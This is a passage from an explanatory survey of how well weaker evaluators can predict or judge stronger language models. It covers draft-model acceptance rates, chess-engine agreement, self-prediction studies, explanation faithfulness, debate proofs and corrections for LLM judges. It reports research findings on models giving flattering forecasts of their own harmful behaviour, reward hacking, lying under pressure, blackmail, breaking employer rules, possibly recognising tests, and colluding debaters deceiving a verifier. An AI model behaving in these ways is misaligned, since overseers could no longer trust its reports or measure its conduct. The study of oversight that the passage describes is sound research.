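An 80% match rate per token is far too low to predict a whole reply. At that rate, the chance of matching 100 tokens in a row is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. At a 98% match rate, the chance is about 13%, and an even chance would require a rate of about 99.3%.

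These figures treat tokens as independent and equally difficult, which Leviathan and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. Real text mixes easy and hard passages, which makes long matches more likely. If a small model matched every token in half of all replies and 60% of tokens in the other half, its average would still be 80%, but it would match 100 tokens in a row about half the time. The mixture also affects published rates. Because a pass ends at the first error, drafts reach their third or fourth token mostly in easy passages. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) adjusts for this before comparing positions.

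The draft model also gets help that a real forecaster would not have. After each error, the large model supplies the right token, and the next draft starts from the corrected text. This doesn't change the chance of matching all 100 tokens, since one error spoils the match. But an evaluator who needs only 80 correct tokens out of 100 can't count on getting them from a model with 80% acceptance. After its first error, an uncorrected forecast continues from text the large model didn't write, so it may soon be about something different from the large model's output.

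### Acceptance by task

Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Bench*, tested several kinds of draft on 880 prompts in eleven categories. Each draft had three tokens, so a pass could produce at most four. These are some of the average numbers of tokens per pass under greedy decoding:

| Task | Llama 1B for Llama 70B | Qwen3 0.6B for Qwen3 235B | EAGLE3 for Llama 70B | Built-in draft for Qwen3-Next |
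|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.72 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.34 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 2.69 | 2.45 | 3.13 |
| Multilingual | 2.59 | 2.87 | 1.71 | 3.19 |
| Role-play | 2.14 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| All eleven categories | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.44 | 2.81 |

The first two columns are for independent draft models, whose only input is the text. If every token had the same chance of acceptance, the Llama pair's average of 2.44 tokens per pass would correspond to a chance of about 68%. The same conversion gives about 75% for coding and 59% for role-play. Chen and colleagues suggest that code is easier to predict partly because it contains many standard sequences, such as the opening line of a loop. With random sampling, the Llama pair's average falls to 1.98 tokens per pass.

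The other two columns show drafts that use the large model's computation. EAGLE3 is a small network that reads the large model's internal activations, and Qwen3-Next has a component for predicting several tokens ahead, trained along with the rest of the model. An evaluator with black-box access has neither, so the independent drafts are the fairer guide to what it could predict. But access to the internals doesn't guarantee better predictions. EAGLE3 did badly on multilingual prompts, probably in part because such drafts usually work with a reduced vocabulary, and EAGLE3's lacked about 22% of the tokens in that category.

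A developer can also train a draft on text that the large model has written. *AngelSpec* (2026) reports this for a built-in draft of three tokens. The share of first tokens accepted rose only from 79.9% to 81.4%, but the share of passes in which all three tokens were right rose from 26.6% to 52.4%. Before this training, the draft became less accurate with each token it added to its own guesses. Afterwards, it was right about 80% of the time at each position, provided the earlier tokens were right.

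The highest agreement comes from a comparison in which the small model predicts each token from the large model's preceding text, rather than continuing from its own guesses. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and checked at every position whether a 1.5-billion-weight model would have picked the same next token. The small model was distilled, meaning that it had learned by imitating a larger model's answers. The two agreed on 93.2% of tokens in mathematics, 89.7% in code and 79.8% in question answering. If agreement at each token were independent, even a 93.2% rate would produce a 100-token match only about once in 1,100 attempts.

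The ranking of tasks by acceptance rate isn't the same for every pair of models. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used a 1.1-billion-weight draft model for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and found acceptance rates of 56.5% in chat, 53.8% in code and 51.8% in mathematics. The chance of three acceptances in a row was between 14% and 18%. Abdellatif suggests that both models had learned the same stock conversational phrases, while the small one was poor at arithmetic. These figures are weak evidence of how predictable current models are, because the models are old and the averages are lowered by including the draft model's second and third choices.

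Agreement can also fall as an answer gets longer. In *Test-Time Speculation* (2026), the average on a set of mathematics problems dropped from 3.7 tokens per pass in the first 10,000 tokens of output to 1.5 in the last 10,000. This may be due to how developers train draft models rather than a general limit on small models. Abramovich and colleagues found that EAGLE3 draft models rapidly lost accuracy on inputs longer than those used in training, and that a simple adjustment restored much of the lost accuracy.

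### The effect of the size gap

The two independent drafts in the table have almost the same average, although one target is 70 times the size of its draft and the other about 390 times. The pairs come from different model families, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Leviathan and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2022 with LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion weights. Under greedy decoding, drafts with 100 million, 2 billion and 8 billion weights had acceptance rates of 61%, 71% and 75%. Making the draft 80 times larger reduced the rejection rate by only about a third, from 39% to 25%.

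Similar training matters as well as size. *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) found that changing the size of the target model had little effect, but acceptance fell when the target had received extra training that the draft had not. Most independent drafts come from the same family as their targets. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on the same data as the large model. An outside evaluator would rarely have a draft model so well matched to the model being evaluated.

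Developers choose draft models for speed, so a slower evaluator could often predict more accurately. Leviathan and colleagues tried drafts of different sizes for an 11-billion-parameter translation model. The largest had an acceptance rate of 82% and the smallest 75%, but the smallest gave twice the speed-up. A simple table that predicts each token from the one before it was right about 20% of the time.

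### Agreement in chess

Chess lets researchers compare agreement with playing strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves of human players with those of Leela, a neural-network chess engine. The strongest versions picked the human's move at most 46% of the time. One version matched 40% of moves, whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The purpose was to predict people, but if each player had used their own move as a forecast of Leela's, they would also have been right 40% of the time. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1900 should score about 99% against one rated 1100, yet both would have predicted Leela's moves equally well. The comparison is imperfect because players of different strength reach different positions, and the weaker players' games may contain more obvious moves. Someone trying to guess the engine's move, instead of looking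 for a good one, might also do better than 40%.

Agreement varies a lot between positions, even in the opening. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* compared opening books, which are stored collections of moves for the start of a game. The overlap between the human and engine choices averaged 0.605 over 26 positions, but ranged from 0.33 to 1.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) records whether players choose the engine's best move, and describes each position by how many continuations the engine has to search and how much better its best move is than its second-best. These measures suggest two reasons why a forecaster might disagree with the engine. When the best two moves are almost equally good, a forecaster will often name the wrong one, but playing it would hardly weaken the position. When one move is much better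 but takes a long search to find, a weaker player is likely to predict the wrong move and also miss the win.

### The tokens that decide the outcome

Near ties cause disagreement between language models too. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how far a draft model's probabilities must differ from the large model's before greedy decoding can reject the draft's choice. Suppose the large model gives two tokens 52% and 48%. A draft model that gives them 49% and 51% picks the second token instead of the first, although it is off by only three percentage points. If the large model gives them 90% and 10%, the draft model has to be off by at least 40 points to pick the second.

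Many of these errors don't change the meaning. Whenever the two models chose different tokens, Fu and colleagues had the large model finish the sentence from each token, and another model judged whether the meaning had changed. The models disagreed on 10.8% of all tokens, but the meaning changed for only 4.9% of all tokens. Many of the remaining disagreements were like "let us" for "let's", which counts as an error under an exact criterion but doesn't affect the answer.

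The remaining disagreements had large effects on the final answers. When the small model worked alone, its final answer differed from the large model's on 45% of questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the large model was 4.8 times as accurate. Fu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose which tokens the large model would write. When the large model wrote only 12.9% of the tokens, accuracy rose to 4.6 times that of the small model alone, so those tokens accounted for nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

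An average acceptance rate can hide the error that a safety evaluator cares about. Suppose a large model answers a dangerous request with 100 tokens, and the first token determines whether it will help or refuse. A draft model that gets this token wrong receives the correct one and may then predict the other 99. Its acceptance rate would be 99%, even though it failed to predict whether the large model would help.

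A small model's uncertainty gives some warning of such errors. One measure of it is entropy, which is higher when the model's predictions spread more widely over different tokens. In Fu and colleagues' data, the small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high where a disagreement changed the meaning as it was elsewhere. An evaluator could use this to decide which parts of a forecast to distrust, but would still miss cases where the small model is confidently wrong.

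## Experiments on behaviour: predicting another model's answers and tendencies

An evaluator usually needs to predict which answer a model will choose, or how often the model will do something, such as give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. It seldom needs the model's exact words. A small model can match most of a large model's tokens and still get the answer or the frequency wrong, so researchers have also tested these predictions directly.

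Some experiments test cross-prediction, in which one model predicts another's behaviour, and others test self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own. In self-prediction, the evaluator and the system are equally capable because they are the same model. In several experiments, other models predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as the model itself did.

### Models that predict themselves

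A model's prediction of how it would answer a question may not match its actual answer, because "How would you answer this?" is a different prompt from the question itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts. They compared each model's predictions with those of a second model trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model has access to facts about itself that an outside observer lacks.

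Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated the training on four newer models with 30,000 examples. In a typical example, the model had to predict the second word of its own reply. On new categories of prompt, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and the other three models improved too. Before the training, Llama's accuracy was barely above the 43.2% it would have got by always guessing the most common answer.

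Untrained models also do badly on other questions about themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question, using prompts about mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. They ran each model several times to see what it did, and separately asked it what it would do. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both models had predicted that the addition wouldn't change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use a function from a list of standard ones, but it did so in only one of five runs.

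Raw accuracy can be misleading on such questions. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a forecaster can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best simple rule that ignores the details of each example, and call the difference skill. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. This is closer to perfect than it sounds, because even a flawless forecaster would score below 1. In the example above, a flawless forecaster's skill would be only 0.05.

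Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models on many such questions, which raised the models' average skill. To test whether the models had learned to introspect, the researchers also asked them to predict each other's behaviour. After training on how likely an edit was to change an answer, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself did. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction on the same task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a forecaster's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

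Being an outsider need not seriously handicap a weaker evaluator, but being less skilled may. Even skill doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. To build their training data, Zeng and colleagues had a separate model propose edits that would either change the target model's answer or leave it the same. The separate model often misjudged which edits would change the answer, so they tested every edit on the target and returned the failures for revision.

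### Predicting an answer from an explanation

People often ask a model to explain its answer in the hope of learning what it will do next time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help. Their experiment has five steps:

1. A model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
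2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which for most datasets means a real record that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol level.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer. It forecasts how the first model will answer the second case.
4. The predictor makes the same forecast with the explanation in view.
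5. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers score both forecasts.

They did this for 18 models with 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets, which covered three diseases, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. The simulatability gain is the rise in the predictor's accuracy once it has the explanation. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

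normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations raised predictors' accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

These figures are averages over five predictors, which differed a good deal:

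| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash without explanations did better than Qwen3-32B with them, so using a more skilled predictor helped at least as much as adding explanations. This comparison is rough, because the last two predictors made only about a sixth as many forecasts as the others. All five predictors also tended to expect too much change. Without explanations, when the model being predicted gave the same answer to both cases, they wrongly forecast a different one 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%, so they helped partly by correcting this bias.

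Most of the predictors were smaller than the leading models they forecast, which makes this a fairly direct test of less capable evaluators. The leading models were no harder to predict. Without explanations, the predictors averaged 74.0% accuracy on Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.5% on GPT-5.2, but only 65.7% on Qwen 3 0.6B and 63.8% on Gemma 3 1B, two of the smallest models in the experiment. Qwen 3 0.6B gave almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, and predictors that expect sensible judgements will often get such a model wrong. But the questions were short and needed little expertise, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker evaluator could predict a strong model's answer to a problem that the evaluator can't understand.

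### When explanations mislead

An explanation can also lead an evaluator to a wrong prediction. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little strong because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

A model's explanation of one answer sometimes wrongly predicts its answer to a similar question. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. The principle still favoured continuing, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

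Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, which means that predictors did better without its explanations. An evaluator that relied on the overall averages would therefore trust explanations too much on the dilemmas. On the income data, explanations were no more misleading than usual when the two cases differed in race, sex or age, but they were more misleading when the cases differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that models have difficulty putting complicated judgements into words, and see little sign that they were hiding social bias.

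No predictor could have been right every time, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two open models repeatedly to work out how well an ideal predictor would do if it knew each model's most common answer to every question. Its normalised gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B (about 94% accuracy) and 91% for Gemma 3 27B (about 97% accuracy). The actual normalised gain was about 35% for both. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from something other than randomness, and a better predictor or a better explanation could in principle remove them.

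### Forecasting how often a model does something

Blandfort and Pawar tested how well various methods forecast a model's tendencies, measured as rates of behaviour, rather than its single answers. They used nine existing tests and twelve models, counting three frontier models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each test measures a separate rate for each of its conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees.

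They score a forecast by its correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Suppose a model gives in 10%, 20% and 60% of the time in three subjects. Forecasts of 1%, 2% and 6% would have a correlation of 1, although each is far too low. The score therefore measures whether an evaluator can identify where a behaviour is most common, which is useful for deciding where to look, but not whether it can estimate how common the behaviour is.

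These are the average results for the main methods:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's forecast of itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's forecast of the model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
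| The model's forecast of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' forecasts of themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself was almost useless by this measure. Models did better when they saw the exact questions, but their answers to the same questions about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour at least as well. Their forecasts about themselves correlated nearly as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models predict their own behaviour from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

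Asking a model about itself consistently made its forecast more flattering. When they had only a description to go on, models forecast rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their forecasts for themselves were also lower than the measured rates, most of all on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool. The models flatly denied that they would, and on that test their forecasts were on average 42 points too low for themselves and 35 points too low for AI agents in general. The researchers also tried a survey technique that lets people admit to embarrassing behaviour by reporting how many items on a list apply to them without saying which, but it produced no useful forecasts.

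The best forecast ignored the model altogether and used the average behaviour of the others. It did very well on some tests:

- On reward hacking, the correlation was 0.89. This test offers the most points for an answer that the model believes is wrong, and measures how often the model picks it.
- On capability, meaning the share of correct answers in each academic subject, it was 0.83.
- On lying under pressure, it was 0.73.

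It failed on a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. The agent has a long list of rules, and a customer keeps demanding something that the rules forbid. The correlation between one model's rate of violations and the average of the others was −0.09. Each correlation was calculated from only seven conditions, so the figure is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that knowing the other models' rates helps to predict a model's own.

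Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the behaviour in each test is specific to the model. Their estimate is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation with the average of other models and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, it would be 44%. Their estimates are about 4% for capability and 10% for reward hacking, but 97% for the airline test. Models tend to find the same subjects difficult, but they break an employer's rules in different circumstances. The average of other models is therefore a good guide only to behaviour that models share, and using it requires existing measurements of those models under the same conditions.

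A seemingly easier alternative is to test the model on imitations of the real scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write such scenarios from a short description, and measured how the model under test behaved in them. On average, its rates of behaviour in the imitations had a correlation of only 0.14 with its rates in the real scenarios. The correlation reached 0.56 on a test of extreme behaviour such as blackmail, but fell to 0.27 when the model writing the scenarios also saw the real test material. It then copied the format of the real scenarios, including the email inbox, but mostly failed to recreate the pressure that led models to misbehave. Observing a model's behaviour is therefore not always better than asking about it, because the test scenarios may differ from the real ones in ways the evaluator overlooks.

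### Small models that forecast right and wrong answers

Capability is one of the easier things to predict from outside. An assessor model, often a small one, predicts whether another model will answer a question correctly. A developer trains it on questions the other model has already attempted and the results. The assessor needn't be able to answer the questions itself, because it only has to learn which kinds of question the other model tends to get wrong.

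An assessor's accuracy needs the same correction that Zeng and colleagues apply. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, an assessor that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time without learning anything about individual questions. A useful assessor must identify the questions the model will get wrong.

The average of other models' scores can serve as a crude assessor of how well a model will do on a whole subject. It correlated with actual scores at 0.83, compared with 0.43 when models saw the questions and forecast their own scores. Models may be poor assessors of themselves partly because they need to know the correct answer to tell whether their own is correct. A model that is confident in a wrong answer will expect to get the question right.

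Supplying the correct answer doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 was shown the answer that the test counted as correct and estimated that it would give that answer 60% of the time, but it never did in five trials. A subject average would not have revealed this error, because it covers many questions. Forecasting individual answers requires a record detailed enough to show what the missed questions have in common.

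### Can an older model forecast a newer one?

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, received a model's name and its measured rates in some conditions, and had to forecast its rates in others. The analyst is older than the study's three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), so its forecasts for them test whether a less capable evaluator can predict a more capable system.

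Averaging the published results for each model gives a correlation of 0.33 for the frontier models, counting both reasoning settings, and 0.25 for the six smaller ones. When the analyst received the record as a single block of text, the averages were 0.31 and 0.30. Neither comparison is evidence that the newer models were harder to forecast. But the tests included in the average vary between models, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.25 may not mean much.

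The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, also did better than the models did when they read their own records, by an average of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). This may simply be because Claude Sonnet 4 is good at reading tables of results. To test whether models have an advantage in reading their own records, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The correlations averaged 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others, so the models showed no such advantage.

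A weaker evaluator can therefore forecast some tendencies of a stronger model if it has a record of that model's behaviour. The forecasts are rough, and their quality depends on the test. Across all the models, the analyst's correlation was 0.66 for lying under pressure and 0.48 for reward hacking, but −0.12 for the airline test and −0.04 for a test of discrimination by age, race and sex. The record also came from the same test as the behaviour the analyst was forecasting. Extending results from some academic subjects to others is much easier than forecasting a kind of behaviour nobody has measured.

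### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

If models knew things about themselves that no outsider could learn, a weaker evaluator would have a reason to ask them. Mayne and colleagues think that they do have some such knowledge. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the predictors did slightly worse. The original explanations had the higher normalised gain in all five families:

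| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(Rounding explains why some differences are 0.1 off.)

These differences are in points of normalised gain. Predictors without explanations were wrong a little under 30% of the time, so the advantage is only about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Another model's explanation was roughly nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a plausible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it.

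It's also doubtful that the remaining tenth is evidence of privileged knowledge, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same as the first model's. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasised low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors forecast correctly when given the model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's. This shows that the explanations reflected real differences between the models, but an outsider who had studied many of GPT-5.2's answers might still have worked out that it gives a lot of weight to length of service.

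Blandfort and Pawar gave outsiders that kind of evidence and found that the model predicted its own behaviour no better than they did. They also argue that the outsider in Binder and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on a limited number of examples, may have lost because it had seen too little, even if it could have learned everything relevant from a longer record. They consider the measured behaviour of other models a stronger comparison.

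The two studies also tested different things. In Mayne and colleagues' study, predictors forecast a model's answer to one case very similar to the one it had just explained. The explanations helped less as the cases became less similar. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models described how their own behaviour varied across many situations. A model could correctly explain a particular answer without being able to estimate how often it lies under pressure.

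Training experiments support this distinction. Training raised Llama's accuracy on single replies from 45.8% to 73.6% but barely improved its forecasts of its own tendencies, where the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a reply already contains information about that reply, so training only has to teach the model to report it, whereas no single computation contains a rate over many situations. Researchers could test this hypothesis by looking for the rates in a model's internal activations.

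The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Mayne and colleagues had thousands of pairs of cases, enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' forecasts of themselves with their forecasts for AI agents in general, and found a difference of −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.03. That range is compatible with a very small advantage for self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues' mixed results are too, because a difference in general ability between two models could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

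The evidence is therefore consistent with models having a little privileged knowledge about their individual answers, but not enough to matter much to an evaluator. A model's explanations are useful because they help predictors, whether or not that help comes from privileged knowledge. To predict tendencies, an evaluator does better to measure similar models, or to ask the model how AI agents in general would behave, than to ask it about itself. Asking about AI agents in general at least removes most of the model's bias towards describing itself favourably.

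### Long tasks and systems with something to hide

Most of these experiments used short questions with short answers. Four of Blandfort and Pawar's nine tests involved agents. In those four, even a model that saw the exact test material usually saw only the opening situation and had to forecast how a long exchange with users and tools would develop. The correlations on these tests were between 0.06 and 0.22, compared with 0.20 to 0.43 on the other five. Poor self-knowledge may explain part of this, but long exchanges are hard for any forecaster to predict.

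GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool under any of the ten PropensityBench conditions in the final comparison, and never chose the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar left these results out of the averages because a correlation can't be calculated when every measured rate is zero. A forecast of "never" would have matched the measurements perfectly, but they couldn't tell whether GPT-5.5 would also behave well in real use or had recognised the scenarios as tests.

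None of the experiments gave a model a reason to make itself hard to predict. Mayne and colleagues note that explanations might stop being useful if a model tried to hide its reasoning, and they occasionally saw signs that models suspected they were being tested. Even without a motive to hide anything, a system's forecasts of its own behaviour can be wrong in a reassuring direction, as the flattering self-reports show. Predicting from the average behaviour of other models avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. But it can't reveal a harmful tendency that only one model has, so an evaluator who suspects one has to study that model itself.

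## When the evaluator only has to judge the output

An evaluator that can't predict a model's answer may still be able to recognise a good one. Someone who couldn't have written a program can run it and see whether it works. Judging an answer sometimes takes far less computing time or skill than producing it. For other tasks, judging is just as hard, and the evaluator will make mistakes.

### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

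Suppose a system has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The simplest method is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. A judge given the answer "83 and 97" can check it with one multiplication.

The difference in effort between factoring a number and checking its factors grows quickly with the size of the number. The two unknown factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in Christiano's example, have about 309 digits each. Multiplying two such numbers by the school method takes about 95,000 one-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. If a system produced the factors, a judge could confirm them without knowing how the system found them.

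Many tasks lack this advantage, or have it in only one direction. As with Pérez-Acle's safe, an engineer can usually confirm a security flaw once someone points it out, but it's harder to confirm that a program has none.

### Questioning a stronger system

A weak verifier can check more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing time questions a prover that has much more and may be lying. For example, suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind verifier, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier takes one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover has to guess, and if she repeats the test 20 times, the chance that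 every guess is correct is about one in a million.

The verifier learns that the balls differ in a way she can't see, because she can keep track of which is which by other means. As in Mahran's echo test, a system could hide what it can see by deliberately failing the test.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) summarises how much computation a verifier with limited time can check. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time. In later work on delegated computing, the verifier's time grows only in proportion to the length of the input, while the prover carries out a much longer computation.

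These theorems apply to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, which a verifier can consult but can't write out as a formula. When a computation may consult a black box of this kind, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover some of the verifier's power by making two provers compete. In simplified form, the debate works like this:

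1. The first debater gives an answer and writes out every step of the reasoning behind it.
2. The second debater points to a step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking a person if necessary, and the result decides the debate.

If the reasoning has 10,000 steps and the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a capable opponent can point to it. If every step is right, the opponent has no error to point to. The verifier reads only the step the opponent picks and the earlier ones it depends on.

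Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the reasoning is. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate. This holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing time. In the original 2018 debate proposal, the honest debater might have needed unlimited time too.

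The proof assumes that the reasoning breaks into steps that a person could judge, and that the debaters can accurately simulate those judgements. In effect, the stronger party has to predict the weaker one. The proof also assumes that one debater follows the honest strategy, so it doesn't cover two debaters that cooperate to deceive the verifier. It shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will produce a model that uses it.

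### Correcting a judge that makes mistakes

In practice, the judge is often another language model that reads an output and accepts or rejects it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults of such judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. According to the paper, most evaluations still treat the judge's scores as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge in several ways.

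An evaluator can correct the scores by paying experts to mark a small random sample of the same outputs. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly. The judge never accepts a wrong answer but rejects one correct answer in nine, so it accepts 80% overall. Scoring more answers would not remove this ten-point error. Now suppose experts mark 500 of the answers and find 440 correct, or 88%. The judge accepted 390 of the same 500, or 78%. Since it accepts 80% of all answers, the 500 were probably a little harder than average, and the experts' figure is a little too low. The correction is

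corrected score = experts' score + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the marked answers).

The judge's bias affects both terms in the brackets, so it cancels. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. In this example the best weight is 0.5, so the corrected score is 88 + 0.5 × (80 − 78) = 89%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. With an unlimited supply of judge scores, the share saved is ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. They prove that no other unbiased method with the same data can save more, as long as it treats the scoring as a black box. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if

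0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the truth ≤ system's accuracy.

When the judge is no more accurate than the system, correction therefore saves at most half the labels. The actual saving can be much smaller. Here are three possible judges for 1,000 answers from the system that is right 90% of the time:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, out of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Score given to the system | Expert labels saved |
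|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 0 | 80% | 44% |
| Balanced | 850 | 50 | 90% | 20% |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

All three judges are right about 900 of the 1,000 answers, so a developer could advertise "90% agreement with experts" for any of them. To estimate the score to within two percentage points, experts would have to label about 860 answers without a judge, 690 with the balanced judge and 480 with the strict one. The balanced judge happens to give the right score, but the evaluator can't know this without expert labels.

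Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using a model as a judge reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies, using GPT-4 as a judge sometimes reduced the number by almost half, but never by more than half. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

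The bound is looser when judging an answer is easier than producing one. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the theoretical maximum saving rises to 95% of the expert labels. Evaluating a task like factoring, where checking an answer is almost error-free, takes hardly any expert labels. The bound matters most when a new model is better than every available judge at tasks where judging an answer takes about as much skill as producing one.

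An evaluator might also use what it knows about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds these rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. In the example above, an evaluator who knew that the judge accepts eight correct answers in nine and no wrong ones could infer from the 80% acceptance rate that 90% of the answers are correct. But a judge may have different error rates on a more capable system, whose mistakes may be harder to spot, so rates measured on older systems can mislead.

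### Judges that share a system's mistakes

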